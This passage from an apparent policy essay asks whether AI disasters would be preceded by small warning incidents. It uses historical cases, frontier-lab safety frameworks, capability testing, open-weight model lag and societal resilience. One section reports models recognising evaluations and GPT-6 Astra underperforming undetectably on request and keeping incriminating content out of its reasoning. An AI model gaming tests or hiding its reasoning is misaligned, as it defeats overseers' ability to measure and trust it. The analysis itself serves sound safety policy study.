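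So the first reactor had a threshold with no small accident before it, which fits the threshold argument, but there was also plenty of warning. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that many of Fermi's precautions were poor, so his understanding was what prevented a disaster, and that nobody understands AI nearly as well. Even good calculations can miss something. The Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb exploded with three times the expected force in 1954 because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it was inert.

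How well the reactor analogy applies to AI depends on the danger in question. Yudkowsky had in mind an AI that improves itself, with each improvement leading to others, and he called the analogy inexact. One commenter objected that Fermi had a precise model and a specific prediction, while Yudkowsky offered only general warnings. AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* adds that the analogy is about a reactor going from inert to highly reactive, not about the jump in explosive power from ordinary bombs to nuclear ones.

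The analogy fits self-copying software better than self-improving AI, because R describes how copies multiply in the same way that k describes how neutrons multiply. It fits biological weapons badly, because their danger would rise steeply for a different reason and nobody can increase the number of would-be attackers gradually and measure the effect at each step.

### Aum Shinrikyo's failed attacks

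The failed biological attacks by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo warned almost nobody, though failed attacks ought to be ideal warnings of a successful one. In 1990, the cult's members drove around the Tokyo area spraying what was meant to be botulinum toxin. In 1993, they tried again, and then sprayed anthrax from the roof of their building in Tokyo's Kameido district. Investigators have not confirmed any cases of botulism or anthrax from these attacks.

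People in Kameido complained about a foul smell. Officials collected fluid from outside the building, but scientists identified anthrax in it only years later, after the cult's crimes had come to light. The anthrax matched a strain that vets use as a vaccine, which was a main reason the attack failed.

The cult learned more from its failures than the authorities did. It put more effort into chemical weapons, and in June 1994 it released the nerve gas sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing seven people. This precursor was obvious, but the police focused on a local man who had reported the poisoning and whose wife was among the victims. Analysts later found traces of sarin by-products near the cult's compound, and the police planned to raid it. On 20 March 1995, two days before the planned raid, cult members released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and sending thousands to hospital.

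Aum's failures went unnoticed because a weapon that doesn't work usually hurts nobody, and the same reason applies to all-steps tasks in general. Using the vaccine strain was a mistake of knowledge, like that of the Active Site participants who used the wrong pieces of DNA. AI might correct such a mistake without improving anyone's manual skill, and the progress might not be visible until an attack succeeded.

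### Texas City's safety record

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured 180 other people. Operators had overfilled a tower while restarting part of the refinery. Flammable liquid poured out of a vent stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which exploded.

A panel led by James Baker concluded in 2007 that BP had relied on injury rates to judge whether its industrial processes were safe. Those rates were falling, so BP thought its refineries were becoming safer. But injury rates mostly reflect slips, falls and cuts, which have different causes from explosions.

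Suppose workers at a plant suffer 100 minor injuries a year, and the yearly chance of an explosion is 1%. Managers then halve the number of injuries, while poor maintenance doubles the chance of an explosion. In 98 years out of 100, there will be no explosion and the plant's safety record will look twice as good as before.

There were better warnings before the Texas City disaster. The US Chemical Safety Board found eight serious incidents involving the same vent system between 1994 and 2004. In six of them, a cloud of flammable vapour formed near the ground and could have exploded if ignited. Operators had also let the liquid rise too high in most of the tower's recent start-ups. This supports the normal-technology view, because a plant in regular use had small failures that shared a cause with the disaster. Managers missed them partly because they were tracking the wrong safety measure.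 In 2010, the American Petroleum Institute published a standard recommending that refineries count leaks and other signs of process failure.

People who count AI incidents could make BP's mistake. If a developer halved the number of false or abusive answers its chatbot gave, reported incidents would probably fall, even if the same model had become much better at helping someone make a virus.

### The sizes of terrorist attacks

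Small terrorist attacks greatly outnumber large ones. Aaron Clauset, Maxwell Young and Kristian Gleditsch measured this pattern in 2007, using records of attacks worldwide since 1968. Above about a dozen deaths, the chance that an attack kills more than x people falls roughly as x^−1.4. The table shows what this implies for every 1,000 attacks that kill more than ten people.

| Number of deaths | Expected number of attacks |
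|---|---|
| More than 10 | 1,000 |
| More than 100 | 40 |
| More than 1,000 | 1.6 |
| More than 10,000 | 0.06 |

For each attack that kills more than 10,000 people, we should expect about 630 that kill more than 100 people. If AI-assisted attacks followed this pattern, smaller disasters would almost certainly come first.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, about six times as many as the next deadliest attack in the records. Clauset and Ryan Woodard later estimated an 11% to 35% chance of an attack at least that large during the four decades they studied. So the attacks were unusual but consistent with the pattern.

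Smaller attacks had not prepared people for September 11. A truck bomb at the World Trade Center had killed six people in 1993, but it had little in common with an attack by aircraft. Hijackings were more similar, and there had been hundreds of them, but airlines drew the wrong lesson from them. Most of those hijackers wanted hostages or a flight to another country, so airlines taught crews to cooperate, which didn't work against hijackers who meant to crash the planes.

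The pattern also comes mainly from attacks with bombs and guns, and there have been too few biological attacks to show whether they follow it. In 2001, letters containing anthrax were mailed to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. But anthrax is not contagious the way some viruses are, so this attack provides little evidence about how often an attack with a contagious virus would stay small.

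### The Morris worm

In November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself across the internet. Within about a day it had reached an estimated 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet. The program had a few forerunners. Researchers had been experimenting with programs that moved between computers since the early 1970s, and in December 1987 a Christmas greeting that forwarded itself had clogged IBM's internal network. But the greeting spread only when people opened it, while Morris's worm spread without anyone doing anything.

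Morris had meant to stop multiple copies from building up on one machine. The worm checked whether a copy was already running, but one time in seven it stayed even if one was, so that owners could not keep it out by faking a reply. That rate was far too high, and copies piled up until many machines could barely work.

The worm deleted nothing, and few essential services relied on the internet in 1988. It was therefore a warning that did little harm, and people acted on it. Researchers analyzed the worm and sent out fixes within days. Within weeks, the US Defense Department's research agency had set up an emergency team at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate responses to future attacks.

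That did not prevent later worms from doing far more damage. One of Morris's methods exploited a buffer overflow, in which a program accepts more data than it has room for. In January 2003, the Slammer worm used another flaw of this type and reached most of the roughly 75,000 vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Microsoft had released a fix six months earlier. Better automated testing and patching did eventually make the internet safer, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, but fifteen years after the Morris worm had clearly shown the danger of buffer overflows, tens of thousands of machines were still vulnerable to them.

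Hospitals, banks and power companies now depend on the internet, so the first successful AI worm could do much more harm than the Morris worm did in 1988. But defenders have decades of experience that nobody had then.

### What makes small failures likely and useful

The table compares these cases with self-driving cars, one of Narayanan and Kapoor's best examples.

| Case | How often people tried | How much the harm varied | Whether people saw the cause |
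|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | Constantly | From a scratch to a death | Usually |
| First reactor | Once at full size | Almost none until past the threshold | Yes, from calculations and instruments |
| Aum's biological attacks | A few times in five years | None confirmed | No |
| Texas City refinery | Daily | From a leak to an explosion | They could have, but watched injury rates |
| Terrorist attacks | Many times a year | From no deaths to thousands | Usually, for familiar methods |
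| Internet worms before 1988 | A few times | From nuisance to clogged networks | Yes, mostly within the affected networks |

Small failures are most likely when people use a technology often and for many purposes, because it will probably go wrong somewhere unimportant first. The amount of harm also has to vary, as when a refinery leaks a little, whereas a faulty weapon may do nothing at all. Small failures are useful only if people can see what caused them. Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay contrasts transport with social media on this point. After a crash, investigators can usually tell whether the vehicle was at fault, and its maker's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media causes, although billions of people use it.

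Narayanan and Kapoor also list industries in which companies once competed by neglecting safety until regulation changed their incentives, including steamboats, mining, meatpacking and aviation. Accidents in these industries were frequent, ranged from minor to terrible, and usually had an identifiable cause. This history is good evidence about AI in offices, cars and hospitals, where the same is broadly true, but poor evidence about biological weapons, because attempts are few and secret, and most would leave no visible harm. Any argument from history is also biased, because a technology whose first serious accident destroyed civilisation would not appear in the record.

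AI agents that do ordinary work are more like the refinery than the reactor. They run millions of times a day, their mistakes vary greatly in size, and developers can often read what they did. Copies of AI on neglected household devices might fail just as often, but nobody would be looking. For biological weapons, the reactor is a more hopeful precedent than the industries, because Fermi's team managed without small accidents to learn from. But the team knew what to measure and what value of k would be dangerous, while nobody has an equally reliable measure of how close an amateur with AI is to making a virus.

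## Can testing take the place of incidents?

Like Fermi's team, AI companies are trying to measure how close they are to a danger before they reach it. They test a model's abilities before release and add safeguards if the results reach a level chosen in advance. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed work on a new model and tightened security around it because of test results, before anyone had linked the model to any harm. But testing only works if it measures the right ability and the company acts on the results even when doing so costs it money.

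### How a safety framework works

In a safety framework, a company promises to delay any model that has a certain dangerous ability until certain safeguards are in place. Karnofsky calls these promises "if-then commitments." To write a framework, a company picks a danger, describes the ability that would create it, designs tests for that ability, and decides which safeguards would make a model with that ability acceptable.

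The table gives two levels from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and two from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines the last level.

| Level | What the model can do | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| CB-1 (Anthropic) | Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known chemical or biological weapon | Filters dangerous requests, vets users who need exemptions, looks for ways round the filters, protects the model from theft |
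| CB-2 (Anthropic) | Stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon of this kind | Applies protections at least as strong to more kinds of use, and advises governments on detecting the threat |
| High, for biology (OpenAI) | Meaningfully help a beginner cause severe harm | Adds safeguards before release |
| Critical, for cybersecurity (OpenAI) | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal | Adds stronger safeguards during development as well as before release |

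Under Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, the weapon must be able to do at least as much damage as COVID-19, and the attackers might have millions of dollars and staff with recent doctorates from leading universities. Anthropic asks what they could do with the model that they could not have done with the best AI of 2023. If it compared each model with the previous one instead, small improvements might add up without any one of them crossing the threshold.

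The company's own people make the decision. At Anthropic, staff experts draft a risk report every three to six months, and the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" approve it. Anthropic must get an outside review only if the report both covers a model that has passed the threshold for automating AI research and leaves important information out of its public version. An oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can also demand a review, but The Next Web wrote after the August report that the trust had not asked for one.

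GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that level. Without waiting for proof, it isolated Astra's test environments, encrypted the model, monitored everything the model did as an agent, and paused internal work that did not meet the new rules.

*Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence OpenAI gathered next. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it broke into both.

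OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold. It released the model two days later, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Crossing the threshold slowed the release but did not stop it. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work.

OpenAI had also paused some of its training for two weeks that summer, but that pause was a response to the attack on Hugging Face. A test of hacking ability would not have found the weak security around training that the attack exposed. No incident had yet shown the ability that the tests found in Astra.

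The outcome also depends on whether the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI judges that itself. In tests where attackers tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each try were independent, someone who made eight tries would have about an even chance of getting at least one request past the model. OpenAI therefore also uses separate filters and monitors accounts.

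### Getting a warning early

Karnofsky uses the term "tripwire" for a dangerous ability that should trigger safeguards. He suggests pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest test of that ability that anyone could run in practice. For biological weapons, the model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still be no use in a real attack, but nobody would have a practical way to find out. Karnofsky thinks developers should then assume a strong possibility that the danger is real.

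Limit evals are slow and expensive, so developers mostly run easier tests of abilities a model would need to pass a limit eval. Failing an easy test is good evidence that a model is safe, but passing one may be only weak evidence that it is dangerous. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that 99% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones would pass. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to about 0.1%. If it passes, the chance rises to 35%, which is a good reason to run a harder test. But once safe models have improved enough that 95% of them pass too, a pass leaves the chance at about 10%.

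A warning also has to come early enough to act on. In its first framework, from 2023, Anthropic called for a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and the threshold, measured in effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better training methods). It also had to test again after every fourfold increase. Since four is less than six, at least one test should have fallen inside the buffer, however steeply the danger rose beyond it.

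Testing can take the place of incidents only if somebody can tell how far a model is from the threshold. Anthropic dropped its requirement for a sixfold buffer in 2024 because the science of testing was not mature enough to make such predictions confidently. In its log of changes, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly at the time, but added that numerical predictions might become necessary later.

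### What tests can miss

Some tests have become too easy to be useful. According to Axios, Anthropic was less confident in its August assessment of an unreleased model than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Without such tests, a company has to rely more on judgement. Anthropic had already written in February that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research required more subjective assessments than it would like. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about this threshold in the February risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Part of the evidence came from a survey about how people used the model, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, its framing and how finely its questions distinguished between answers.

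OpenAI dealt with this problem by building a new test from recent software flaws. Replacing a biology test is harder. A laboratory trial like Active Site's takes so long that the models tested may be out of date before the results come out, and a developer that ran one before each release would release far fewer models. Written tests are faster, but they leave out manual skills. A developer could run laboratory trials regularly and use written tests in between to judge whether the models' advice had improved at a step where beginners had failed.

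A model might also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists as a limitation that this may be more common than the company believes. OpenAI found that when researchers told GPT-6 Astra to do badly on tests, it could do so without being detected. Astra was also better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and less likely to include anything incriminating. A low score from a recent model is therefore less reassuring than the same score from an older one. High scores don't have this problem, because a model cannot easily fake a working exploit.

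Developers can also get low scores by accident. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason in writing or taking the best of several answers. It thought the risk of a large underestimate was low, and began tracking these gaps. Such omissions can matter a lot. Adding "Let's think step by step" to prompts, for example, greatly raised arithmetic scores.

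### Moving the threshold

Anthropic's revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons took effect on 26 May 2026, and Anthropic explained the change in its August Risk Report. The old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" attackers, while the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. Some of those models might have crossed the old one.

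Anthropic says it made the change because the new wording better reflects the danger it is worried about. This is reasonable up to a point, because a model can significantly help a scientist just by speeding up a literature search. However, the blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new threshold considers only one route to a weapon. A team might also succeed because AI made its ordinary researchers much faster, without replacing any rare expert.

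The change had less practical effect than the wording suggests. gentic.news reports that Anthropic introduced protections for both levels with Mythos 5, although it judged the model to have reached only CB-1. Anthropic recommends that any developer whose model passes the upper threshold show that even well-funded attackers could not reliably get around its safeguards or misuse a stolen copy. But Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard alone.

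That caution dates from February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its whole framework. It had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, they will lose the ability to do safety research and leave the careless ones to set the pace. Every developer can make this argument, and if they all do, none will stop at any threshold. Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong case that the risk is contained. It also promises to match its competitors' safeguards if all of them can make such a case.

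Anthropic defends flexible tests too, arguing that tests fixed years in advance may miss new risks or be too cautious. Flexibility can also lead a company to act sooner. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic declared in November that it had met its threshold for AI speeding up AI research. It based this on what it expected from future models, and did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models later that month so that safety measures could keep up.

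These announcements, like the thresholds, mark decisions rather than sudden increases in danger. OpenAI's description of Astra went from "cannot rule out Critical" to "Critical" in 25 days because the company had collected more evidence.

### Waiting, testing or acting first

How good tests need to be depends on the cost of being wrong. The table below compares three policies using invented units of cost.

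Suppose that introducing safeguards before there is evidence causes a loss of 30 units, mostly through delays and missed benefits. If harm rises gradually, waiting causes a loss of 20 units, with 10 from small incidents and 10 from the safeguards people learn to design from them. If harm appears suddenly at a threshold, a catastrophe causes a loss of 1,000 units. Its probability is 20% if people wait for incidents and 5% if safeguards are already in place. Testing takes 2 units and gives a timely warning in four out of five cases. If harm is gradual, people who test can still learn from incidents.

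| Policy | Cost if harm is gradual | Expected cost if there is a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for incidents | 20 | 200 |
| Test, and act on a warning | 22 | 106 |
| Act before there is evidence | 30 | 80 |

Acting first is 10 units worse than waiting if harm is gradual, but waiting is 120 units worse than acting first if there is a threshold. With these numbers, waiting is the best policy only if the chance of a threshold is below about 2%. Testing is best between 2% and 24%, and acting first is best above that.

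If the tests gave a warning in only half of cases, testing would be the best option between about 3% and 11%. So unreliable tests strengthen the case for acting before there is evidence much more than the case for waiting.

The table covers only one danger, but people can imagine many. Acting first against ten speculative dangers would cost 300 units, and most of that might be wasted. Karnofsky therefore sets a high bar for safeguards. They should prevent more expected damage than they cost, including the cost of delaying beneficial uses. If-then commitments help because nobody has to apply the most expensive safeguards until a model has the dangerous ability. But some safeguards take years to develop, such as security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model, so companies have to start on them much earlier.

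### How much time restriction buys

One policy response is to hold back models above a threshold or allow only vetted people to use them. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on the safeguards developers build, how they test them, and whether they are willing or required to hold models back. Anthropic, which Amodei runs, wants outside bodies to judge whether every leading developer has made an adequate case for safety. This would also address the worry that careless competitors will carry on.

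Restricting access to a model is appealing because the company can then watch for misuse, repair its safeguards, ban users and withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that developers permanently lose these options when they release an open-weight model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology in an evaluation by SaferAI, a safety non-profit.

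Restricting closed models therefore gains time only until open-weight models catch up. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag from the date a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro became available to download on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached its level. By 3 December, no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The table compares Raschka's measurement with estimates from AISI and from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

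| Estimate | Ability measured | Leading open-weight models' lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, summer 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short hacking tasks and nearly seven months behind on long attacks against simulated networks. The lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI warned that its result did not show how quickly open-weight models would match the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

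Open models may lag further behind than general benchmarks suggest. *How far behind are open models?* found that the lag is almost twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones. However, the private figures may be too high, because some of the services testers use to run open-weight models run them badly.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. If downloadable models stay six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, anyone will be able to download one with similar hacking ability in March or April 2027. That is enough time to fix a lot of software, if the fixes reach users quickly. In October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could produce working exploits, for about $1,000 each, from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

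Six months would be much less useful for preparing against an epidemic, since stockpiling equipment or improving the ventilation of public buildings takes years. AISI also cautions that its results don't cover other abilities, so the lag in biology could be different.

A short lag also changes the results of the decision table. If open-weight models caught up so quickly that safeguards cut the chance of a catastrophe only from 20% to 16%, testing would be worthwhile only if the chance of a threshold was above 25%, rather than 2%. But the lag makes tests of closed models more useful as forecasts, because a dangerous capability found in a closed model today may be available for anyone to download within months.

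To make restriction last longer, governments would have to restrict open-weight models too. In their reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this would require licences for models and give officials growing control over research. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck. A single discovery that made models much cheaper to train could undo years of restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor also recall that the US government once restricted encryption software because criminals might use it. The courts and later administrations rolled those rules back, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

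### Making attacks harder whatever the model

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather build resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Against biological attacks, they want better screening of DNA orders, closer tracking of dangerous materials, and trusted experts to test the controls by trying to get around them. Against cyberattacks, they want to help schools, hospitals and power companies find their own security flaws, including by rewarding outsiders who report them. These measures work whether an attacker uses a closed model, an open-weight model or a textbook.

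Screening DNA orders is especially useful if making a weapon is an all-steps task. In the earlier 20-step example, AI that prevented three quarters of errors raised an amateur's chance of success from 7% to 52%. If the amateur also had to buy DNA from a supplier whose screening caught nine dangerous orders in ten, that chance would fall to about 5%. But if the amateur could try ten suppliers that each screened independently, the chance that at least one would fill the order would be 65%, and the overall chance of success would rise to 34%. Suppliers would therefore need to tell each other about the orders they refuse.

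AI can also help attackers get past the screening, as SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra showed. Resilience therefore depends partly on what models can do, and restricting this ability would help screening work.

Screening can also supply some of the missing warnings. When a supplier refuses a dangerous order, an attacker has failed visibly and without hurting anyone. Investigators could follow up individual cases, and a rise in refused orders would suggest that more people were making attempts. Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks failed without giving the authorities any such record.

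Resilience is hard to build. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that it requires many agencies, companies and local bodies to work together, and that the US government has done little so far. They suspect that restriction looks attractive partly because a president can order it alone. If a danger goes from unlikely to likely in 18 months, a programme that takes five years to fund and build will be ready too late.

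The two policies can support each other. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restricting advanced models might help in the short run, and that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. They dispute whether restriction should be the main defence, and whether governments would stop at short delays. Supporters of restriction can answer that defenders in biology may need every month they can get. The delay is much less useful if nobody uses it to strengthen defences.

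### Measures that help whether or not there is a threshold

DNA screening, faster software fixes and early detection of outbreaks are useful whether harm rises gradually or suddenly. Suppose a measure of this type costs 5 units in the decision table, prevents half the damage from small incidents, and cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 20% to 15%. It would save 5 units if harm is gradual, which equals its cost, and 50 units if there is a threshold. The measure can therefore be justified without knowing whether there is a threshold or where it is.

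The same applies to reporting near misses and publishing test results for each step of a dangerous task. These reports help people fix problems sooner if harm is gradual, and they may be the only sign that attackers or models are getting close to a threshold if there is one. They would embarrass companies somewhat, and they could help attackers if they were too detailed, so companies might have to send the sensitive parts privately to a government agency or independent institute.

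A permanent ban on powerful open-weight models is much harder to justify without a threshold, because it would deprive researchers and small companies of useful tools. A short delay, during which defenders get access first, would do them far less harm. If the delay turns out to be unnecessary, a company can release the model a few months later, but it cannot recall an open-weight model that it released too soon.
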